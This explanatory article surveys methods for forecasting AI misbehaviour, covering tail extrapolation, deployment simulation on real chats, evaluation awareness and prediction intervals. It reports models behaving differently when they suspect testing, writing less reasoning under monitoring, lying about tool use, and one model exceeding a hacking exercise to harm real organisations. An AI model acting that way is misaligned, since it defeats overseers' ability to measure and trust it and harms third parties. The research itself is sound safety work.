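A rare kind of query can cause a much larger error. Suppose one query in 5,000 uses a trick that the model handles badly. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about 20. The line would describe all the other queries correctly and still miss the worst failures. Measuring the 1,000 test queries more precisely would not help, because if none of them uses the trick, their scores carry no information about it.

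Schwarzer and Niekum found serious underestimates on real user prompts. For prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset of chatbot conversations, they measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. When the method used 44 prompts to forecast the worst case in larger sets, its median forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. The errors did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

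These factors overstate the typical error, because each comes from the deployment size where that model's forecast was furthest below the truth. The shape of the tail is a better explanation for the low forecasts than chance alone. The test sets were very small, but chance alone is unlikely to have produced these errors, since each factor is a median over 200 random draws and the method's known bias pushes forecasts up.

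Another analysis suggests that the shape can change along a single tail. Schwarzer and Niekum used a similar score for Qwen3-0.6B and kept the deployment ten times as large as the test. The average forecast was too low by 2.5 of the units above with 1,000 test prompts, too high by 0.4 with 5,000, and too high by 3.4 with 25,000. If the tail had been straight, the forecast would have been about 0.8 too high at every test size. They suspect that scores approach a ceiling far out in the tail, though their checks did not confirm this. Correcting the forecast using the error at one scale would have made it worse at another.

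Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, an assumption that may fail when users adapt to a model. Small differences in wording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, as Angell and colleagues found when they had another model rewrite harmful requests without trying to make them more effective.

### Better measurements and newer models

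Jones and colleagues mostly used a fixed sentence because repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. With 100 answers per query, a probability of one in 10,000 is usually estimated as zero. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling instead. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.02%. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights.

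They then used these estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries, and the predictions were close. This does not test the line, because they used the observed distribution of probabilities without extending it, which rules out any query worse than the worst one in the test. They also randomly divided a dataset of 25 rewrites of each of 309 requests, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both the test and the deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise proposes more accurate probability estimates as inputs to the forecast, but studies only single-token outputs.

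Other researchers try to estimate the probability of rare behaviour without extrapolating. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt sampling methods from statistical physics. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) split a rare event into a series of more common ones. They keep the prompts that produce the most severe behaviour, generate variations of them, and repeat with a higher threshold. If a tenth of prompts pass the first threshold, and a tenth of the prompts at each stage pass the next, four stages reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000.

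Eshra and colleagues applied this to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to measure excessively long output. They drew their prompts from an artificial distribution of token sequences and warn that the resulting probabilities are not estimates of how often such output occurs in real use.

The extrapolation itself has been tested less on recent models. Jones and colleagues used the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations, and Schwarzer and Niekum leave tests at the scale of leading models to future work. None of these follow-up studies shows whether the extrapolation holds for the strongest models of 2026.

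Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly divide a set of queries into a small test and a large deployment, measure the forecast error, and adjust the model to reduce it. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 for a game about guarding a password and about 14 for a simulated maze with traps. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can also become more predictable by failing more often. In one run without the safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

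Their first attempts on the toxic prompts produced models that replied mostly with asterisks, and they discounted those results. A gentler version kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. This version was trained and tested on the same kind of prompt, so it offers little protection against a kind of query that the training set also lacks.

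## Does behaviour before release predict behaviour after it?

Some misbehaviour is common enough that developers can measure its rate before release rather than extrapolate it. That rate predicts the rate after release only if the test conversations, the software around the model and the model's behaviour all resemble those in real use. Ordinary safety tests seldom meet these conditions, because their writers deliberately choose difficult or provocative prompts, and models often identify these prompts as tests and may behave differently as a result.

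OpenAI has tried to make pre-release testing more like real use through deployment simulation, in which a new model responds to real conversations that users had with its predecessor. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts made this way with behaviour after release, and measured where the errors came from.

### How deployment simulation works

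The method has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
4. Have a grader model with fixed instructions check every reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast, which the developer then freezes.
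5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. In early trials, simulating several replies in a row did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing web search results. The sample left out business customers, OpenAI's programming agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results mainly describe ordinary chat.

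Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind; Williams and colleagues calculated the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect. They registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. On 20 April, after the release, they replaced it with forecasts from a more realistic simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

### Direction and size of the changes

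Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. OpenAI's existing method uses challenging prompts, which are past user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

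These percentages stand for 12 and 7 correct answers out of 13, pooled over three releases. In five cases the simulation was right and the challenging prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, all five cases would favour the simulation only one time in 32. The evidence is a little weaker than this suggests, because three of the five cases concern extremism. None of the models failed any of the challenging prompts on extremism, so that test could not show a change in either direction. When the smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

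The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
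| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools came within 5% of the actual rate, even though that rate had tripled. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. This behaviour was 21 times as common as forecast.

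The simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). Based on the published rates, the no-change assumption also had a median error of about a factor of 1.5, and its largest error was about a factor of 5, compared with 21 for the simulation. The average score depends heavily on a few common behaviours, and the simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts alone had been left out.

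The simulation predicted better than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. This is encouraging because the large changes matter most, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories' rates will change.

The simulation's rates were closer to the outcomes than the challenging-prompt estimates in 6 of 9 categories, with a *p*-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues do not treat this as a confirmed prediction, because they found and corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

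The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before release. The behaviour was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence about whether the search would find rarer ones. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

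### Three comparisons that separate the errors

A forecast of this kind can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users have different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on its own users' conversations instead of those from GPT-5.2.

| Comparison | What differs | Error it measures |
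|---|---|---|
| Simulation on GPT-5.4's conversations against real use of GPT-5.4 | The environment | Environment error |
| Simulation on GPT-5.2's conversations against simulation on GPT-5.4's | The conversations | Conversation error |
| Simulation on GPT-5.2's conversations against real use of GPT-5.4 | Both | Full forecast error |

The error from using old conversations and the error from simulating the environment multiply. Suppose a behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies in the simulation on old conversations, 12 times in the simulation on new ones, and 30 times in real use. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the change in environment for a factor of 2.5, so the forecast from old conversations is too low by a factor of 3. If the behaviour had occurred 10 times per 100,000 replies in real use, the two errors would have cancelled out and the forecast would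 have looked perfect.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The full error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate the simulated replies, which differed from the system that serves ChatGPT users. They have since fixed this. Tool results are harder to reproduce, because a web search repeated weeks later may return different pages or fail. Calculator hacking depends on how the model uses its browser, so it is probably one of the behaviours most sensitive to such differences.

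Changes in what users asked mattered less, perhaps because they had little time to develop. The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from December and January and the GPT-5.4 ones from March, and both came from the same product. Still, in the typical category, rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one model and the next, although changes in OpenAI's instructions to the model may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that sampling only the latest conversations might have reduced the error.

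A developer can check for environment error before release by simulating the old model and comparing the result with its known rate in use. For harassment, the simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 56.0, so the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 was probably too low as well. Multiplying that forecast by 56.0/37.6 gives 54, much closer to the 63.4 observed after release. Across the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures, the same correction reduces the median error from about 1.5 to 1.25. This calculation was made in hindsight on few categories, and the correction increases the error in some of them, but it suggests that part of the error was a stable bias.

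### Which errors come from the data

Environment error is a fault in the data. The simulation measured GPT-5.4 under conditions that its users never encountered, so more conversations would not have reduced the error. Better engineering can remove it without new knowledge of how users or models will change.

Measurement noise played a smaller part. GPT-5.2 supplied about 200,000 conversations, so a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 implies about three observed cases of calculator hacking. With so few cases, the underlying simulated rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, still far below the real rate of 35. For extremism, noise could account for much of the gap between the forecast of 1.3 and the real rate of 4.6.

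Grading errors are harder to detect than other faults in the data because the same grader labels replies before and after release. If it misses half of all fabricated facts both times, the forecast can match the measured outcome even though both are half the true rate.

The forecast assumes that a rate measured on last month's conversations will hold next month, so it can fail if users start asking for different things. Past conversations, however many, can't show how much usage will change. In this study, problems with the data mattered more than changes in usage, at least for the worst errors. But all the releases were successive versions of one chat product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't cover a sudden change in what a model can do, such as access to new tools, which could lead people to use it quite differently.

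### Agents that use tools

The environment matters even more for agents, which may call tools hundreds of times and change files during a single task. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses.

One test of simulated continuations used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A separate model was given a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick out the real one. Without extra information, the simulator's version passed as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

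OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates in this simulation matched its real rates to roughly within the error bars. This is good evidence that the simulated environment was realistic for a model already in use. A new model may take a different path through a task, which makes the record of the original run less useful.

### A test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't see a developer's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations.

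The forecasts were off by a factor of roughly 3 on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. For the three releases in the main study, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

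The test also shows how a large change in users' conversations affects the error, which rose from 1.75 to 2.44. That increase is modest, given that WildChat is two to three years older than the usage it was meant to predict and about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at about its real rate when given the old conversations, although neither of the models in the original conversations was known for it.

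WildChat predicted behaviour much less accurately in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including misrepresenting completed work and lying about tools. They report raw errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories, which is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all the dishonesty categories, including these six. The most likely reason is that raw ratios become very large when a behaviour hardly appears in one of the samples. The direction of the result is more credible than its size, since short chats give a model few chances to misreport work it did with tools.

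Rankings of models may carry over from tests to ordinary use better than rates do. Sheahan and Carroll also had a model judge the replies of 15 models from four developers to 10,000 WildChat conversations. Eleven of the 15 had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of those models had a correlation of 0.97. Both methods may detect a general tendency to behave safely. Sheahan and Carroll also consider a less reassuring explanation, that everyday failures such as poor handling of uncertainty largely determine the Petri scores too.

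### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. To measure it, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own conduct into tests and real use. In every group of traditional evaluations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated ones. A model that can spot a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested during a task, but GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 62% to 76% of cases in alignment evaluations, which look for unwanted tendencies such as deception, compared with 0.12% in real use.

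Newer models appear more likely to suspect that they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several trends that weaken oversight. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

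Anthropic's own figure is lower because it measures something narrower. Its investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. cheema objects that the company doesn't estimate how much awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction, and a forecaster would need both to correct the test results.

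### Why a larger test does not help

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of its replies when it believes the situation is real and in 0.5% when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of test cases, its misbehaviour rate in the test will be

0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 2% = 0.56%.

If the model is suspicious in only 5% of real conversations, its rate in use will be 1.9%, more than three times its rate in testing. A larger test would only estimate the test rate more precisely. With a million independent test cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.55% to 0.57%, which excludes 1.9%.

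The bias can also create a false trend. Suppose an earlier model had the same two rates but was suspicious in only half of its test cases. Its test result would have been 1.25%, so misbehaviour would seem to have fallen by more than half, even though the later model behaved no better in use. A forecast that extended this trend would become less accurate with each generation. The tests would correctly measure how the models behave when tested, but the regularity would fail because the relation between that behaviour and behaviour in use had changed.

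Deployment simulation largely avoids this problem because it uses real conversations. But ordinary conversations seldom put a model in a position to do serious harm. Developers still need invented scenarios to test for that, and these are the easiest for models to recognise as tests.

### Evidence that awareness changes behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from altering a model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model was less likely to mention that it was being tested and more likely to misbehave, as one would expect if suspicion had been restraining it. Suppressing these features may also affect the model in other ways, so the result doesn't show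 how large an effect awareness has on its own.

Monitoring can change what models write as well as what they do. 凤凰网科技 reports an OpenAI finding that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. This matters for forecasts because graders often need the reasoning to recognise dishonesty. For example, Williams and colleagues' grader identifies a fabricated fact by comparing the reply with reasoning that contradicts it. If models stop writing such reasoning down, measured rates of dishonesty could fall while the behaviour continues. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

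### Evidence that it has no effect, or the opposite one

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles while working as agents on long tasks. All six made the safe choice less often in evaluations than in comparable real situations. People usually worry about the opposite, that models behave better in tests than in use.

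Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Saying that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but saying what it was meant to measure had a large effect, improving results when the stated purpose was correct and worsening them when it was wrong. The gap between behaviour in tests and in use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in ordinary work.

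A high rate of awareness is therefore not enough to correct a forecast. Mythos 5.2 had a rate of 96%, but its test results could look too good, too bad or about right, depending on what the model inferred the evaluators wanted. Differences in difficulty could also account for part of the gap between tests and real use, because no two sets of situations are equally difficult.

A security incident shows that even a model's stated belief about being tested can be a poor explanation of its behaviour. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it tried to get malicious code into software that other people use.

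In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less markedly. If awareness of being tested fully explained the attacks, the model should have attacked only in situations it judged harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

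Good test results can also carry over to real use. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI built evaluations from the observed failures and found that improvement on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. Such tests can more easily resemble real work because they are based on failures that happened there, but they cover only failures that somebody has already noticed.

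Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the recreated exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The improvement should persist after release if it comes from better training, but it may not if the newer models are just quicker to recognise the exercise as a test. Repeating the exercise can't show which explanation is correct.

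## How is the likely error of a forecast calculated?

A forecaster who can't tell which of two explanations is right can still estimate how far off the forecast is likely to be, usually as a prediction interval. Every method of calculating this interval uses past data, so it depends on the future resembling the past in some respect.

| Method | What sets the width of the interval | What it assumes about the regularity |
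|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | The spread of curves fitted to resampled data | The chosen kind of curve is right and keeps holding |
| Bayesian fit | All curves compatible with the data and with prior beliefs | The true curve is of a kind the prior allows |
| Latent-variable model | Doubt about ability, plus scatter in scores | Ability keeps rising with model size and data in the same way |
| Learned forecaster | Outcomes of many earlier training runs | New runs behave like the earlier ones |
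| Conformal prediction | Errors of earlier forecasts | New errors are like the earlier ones |

### Error in the curve and scatter around it

The bootstrap, which METR uses for time horizons, measures how much a fitted curve changes when the data change. Bryant and Liu warn against using this spread as the range for a new observation. The spread shrinks as the number of training runs grows, but new runs will still scatter around the curve just as much. The bootstrap also doesn't capture any constant error caused by fitting a curve of the wrong shape.

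Suppose 50 training runs scatter around the true curve with a standard deviation of 2%. Near the middle of the data, the fitted curve has a standard error of about 2%/√50, or 0.3%. A new run will typically miss the curve by 2%, so an interval from the bootstrap alone would be about seven times too narrow. Beyond the data, where the curve is less certain, the interval is too narrow by a smaller factor. A forecaster can correct the interval by adding a randomly chosen past miss to the prediction from each refitted curve, but this still assumes that the curve applies to the new run and that the scatter stays the same size.

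*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each kind of error contributes. It uses the scores of 285 models on 12 benchmarks. The models come from 170 families, each a set of models built in the same way at different sizes. The paper's statistical model describes each system by four latent abilities, such as mathematics and instruction following. Each ability depends on the family and on the logarithms of model size and amount of training data.

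To forecast the score of a large model from its smaller relatives, they repeat three steps many times:

1. Draw values for the statistical model's constants from the range that the data allow.
2. Draw the family's abilities from the range that its smaller members' scores allow.
3. Draw a score from the scatter that the statistical model expects around those abilities.

The prediction interval is the middle 95% of the drawn scores. Cai and colleagues tested this on about ten models left out of the fit, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and nearly all the intervals contained the observed scores. They then fixed the constants and the family's abilities at their average values and redrew only the scores. The intervals kept most of their width, so most of the width came from scatter in the scores rather than estimation error.

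This happens because independent errors add as squares. If scores scatter by 6 points and the estimation error is 2 points, the total is √(36 + 4), or 6.3 points. Removing the estimation error would narrow the interval by only 5%, so adding data from more AI models of the same kind would hardly help. A better statistical model might help more, because the scatter is whatever the current one can't explain. When Cai and colleagues let the amount of scatter depend on model size and training data, some intervals became narrower and others wider.

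The test covered large models for which smaller models from the same family were in the data. It is weaker evidence for cases where a developer changes its training methods between the small models and the large one, because the family's estimated abilities would then reflect the old methods.

### Adding beliefs about the shape of the curve

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, which gives each possible curve a probability before any data arrive. Curves that fit the data well gain probability and the others lose it. The forecast then averages over all the curves, so two curves that fit equally well and diverge later produce a wide interval.

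It is hard to choose a prior that includes the true curve. Lee and colleagues wrote a program that generates artificial scaling curves. Some fall steadily, some fall with one to three breaks in slope, and some fall, rise and fall again. They trained a neural network on 1.6 million of these curves to predict the later part of each from the earlier part. This network, called a prior-fitted network, approximates a Bayesian forecast for a real curve in a single pass. It divides possible outcomes into 1,000 ranges and gives each a probability.

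The paper compares a Bayesian method's central forecasts with those of other Bayesian methods and ordinary curve fits. The table shows typical errors as a percentage of the true value.

| Curves | Prior-fitted network | Best ordinary fit | Best other Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 2.8% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Language tasks | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Large collection of language-model runs | 2.7% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
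| Curves that fall, rise and fall again | 3.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

The network did worse on some simple curves. On machine translation its error was 2.5%, against 1.4% for a Bayesian fit of a single formula. Lee and colleagues suspect that complicated shapes in the prior made it less accurate on these curves.

The network's intervals don't account for future trend breaks. If the visible part of an artificial curve ends in a fall, the fall always continues without another break. Lee and colleagues excluded later breaks because almost anything could follow an unforeseen one, and allowing for it would make the forecasts poor and excessively uncertain. The one clear failure among their plotted examples is a curve that was falling when the visible part ended and then rose. The intervals can therefore be accurate for curves that continue as before but much too narrow for a forecaster who is worried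 about a break.

### Learning the interval from earlier runs

Hu and colleagues trained a network on real curves from 144 training runs, each measured on 66 tasks. The network uses a model's accuracy during the first fifth of a new run, and the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of a sample text, to forecast accuracy for the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves that used the true loss.

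The network outputs five quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the accuracy that the result should fall below nine times out of ten. Training uses the pinball loss, which for a predicted quantile *q* at level *τ* and an outcome *y* is

τ(y − q) if the outcome is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below.

At the 90% level, the penalty is 0.9 for an outcome one point above *q* and 0.1 for an outcome one point below. Raising *q* slightly reduces the average penalty at a rate of 0.9 times the share of outcomes above it and increases it at a rate of 0.1 times the share below. These effects balance when 10% of outcomes are above *q*, so the average penalty is smallest at the correct quantile, whatever the shape of the distribution.

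The range between the 10% and 90% quantiles should contain 80% of outcomes, and it contained 77.6%. This is close, but it is an average, so the intervals could be too wide on some tasks and too narrow on others. It is also weak evidence about runs unlike those in the training data. When Hu and colleagues moved from new training seeds to new model families, the errors of two fitted formulas grew about fourfold. Their network had lower errors than the formulas on those families too, but its training doesn't ensure that its quantiles are right there. They suggest adding conformal prediction to provide a guarantee.

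### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the errors of past forecasts into an interval for the next one. The forecasting method can be anything, including a curve known to be slightly wrong. A 90% interval takes four steps:

1. Collect *n* past forecasts that the same method made without knowing the outcomes, and calculate each log error, ln(forecast ÷ outcome).
2. Ignore the signs and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
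3. Take the error in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. Raise *e* to the power of that error, then divide and multiply the new forecast by the result to get the lower and upper limits.

With 19 past errors, the position is 0.9 × 20 = 18. Suppose the 18th smallest error is 0.69, which corresponds to a factor of two. If the new forecast is a time horizon of 40 hours, the interval runs from 20 to 80 hours.

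If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when sorted with the 19 old ones, it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest. In those cases it is no larger than the 18th smallest old error, so the outcome falls inside the interval. The interval therefore has exactly a 90% chance of containing the outcome, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

The 90% is an average over the sets of 19 errors that a forecaster might have. For any one set, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by 6 or 7 percentage points. A 95% interval requires at least 19 past errors, and a 99% interval requires at least 99. Few AI forecasting methods have been used long enough to produce that many independent errors.

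The counting argument holds only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 errors is equally likely. In forecasting, this means assuming that the regularity is stable. The interval can still be valid if the curve has the wrong shape but misses by similar amounts each time, because the past errors already include the miss. A trend break makes the interval unreliable because the new error is then likely to be one of the largest. If errors follow a bell curve and a break doubles their typical size, a nominal 90% interval will contain only 59% of outcomes, or 42% if the break triples their size. Collecting more errors from before the break would not improve either figure.

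Extrapolation can violate exchangeability even without a break, because errors usually grow with distance from the data. If a forecaster leaves out random training runs and predicts them from the rest, most of them fall between runs used in the fit and are easy to predict. Bryant and Liu therefore measured errors by predicting larger runs from smaller ones. They sorted the runs by compute, fitted the formula to the lowest 40% and predicted the runs above. Then they moved the boundary up by 5 percentage points and repeated this until it passed 85%. They set the interval's upper and lower limits separately, so the interval is lopsided if the formula tends to overestimate.

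This is a clear improvement on random selection, but it has two weaknesses. The runs with the most compute are above every boundary, so the method predicts each of them ten times, and the errors are far from independent. The method also measures errors only over a limited distance. If the runs are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over a thousandfold range of compute, the largest run uses about 63 times as much as the run at the 40% mark. A forecast for a model with 300 times the compute of the largest run would extrapolate further than any prediction the method tested.

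### Backtesting

A backtest applies a forecasting method to past data, using only what was known before each outcome. The resulting errors are the input to conformal prediction and can also be used to compare methods.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six ways of predicting the best benchmark score at a given time. Two fit an S-shaped curve relating the score directly to release date or training compute. The other four are two-step forecasts that use a straight-line extrapolation of a general measure of ability instead of loss. That measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

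They sorted 38 models by release date into four roughly equal groups. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and predicted the one after it, and so on. The table gives typical errors in percentage points across six benchmarks, counting only models that were the best so far.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
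|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for their real forecasts, because compute figures and complete benchmark scores were missing for many leading models. In early 2025 they forecast January 2026 results on three tests of agents, including Cybench, which covers cybersecurity, and RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research and assigns a score of 1 to expert performance. They made separate forecasts for a simple agent and for one with the best available software and prompts.

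| Test | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agent, January 2026 | Date of a high score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (Oct 2025 – Sep 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (Apr 2026 – Apr 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1 in December 2026 (Aug 2025 – May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are for the best agents. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. This score is between the two forecasts and 6 points below the higher one, which is a smaller error than the typical 9.5 points in the backtest.

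The date intervals come from a bootstrap, so they mainly reflect uncertainty in the fitted curves. They extend further towards later dates than earlier ones because the time to a target is the remaining distance divided by the rate of progress, so a resample with a very low rate gives a very late date. The RE-Bench interval spans nearly eight years, partly because Pimpale and colleagues had scores for only eight models.

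The backtest is a limited guide to the error of these forecasts. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, while the forecasts reached almost a year ahead. Using the same backtest to choose a method and measure its error also makes the error look too small, since some of the better results will be due to luck. Nearly all the models came from a period when progress depended mainly on larger pretraining runs. Pimpale and colleagues warn that reasoning models, which were new at the time, could make their forecasts too low.

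A backtest over a calm period contains no errors from trend breaks, so it understates the likely error. Suppose forecasts typically miss by 10% in calm years and by 40% in years with a break, and one year in four has a break. The typical error over the long run is √(0.75 × 0.10² + 0.25 × 0.40²), or about 22%. A backtest on three calm years would give 10%. Including a past break in the backtest helps only if the method had to forecast across it without knowing it was coming. Epoch AI's most accurate model of recent progress, with separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, did not meet this condition.

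### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was right, so forecasters score many forecasts together. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 or 0), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score of a forecast *p* is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

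The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. Like the Brier score, it is best on average when forecasters report the probability they believe, but it penalizes false certainty far more. Suppose a failure occurs after one developer put its probability at 1% and another at 0.01%. Their Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.98 and nearly 1.00, but their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. The log score is therefore more informative about forecasts of rare failures.

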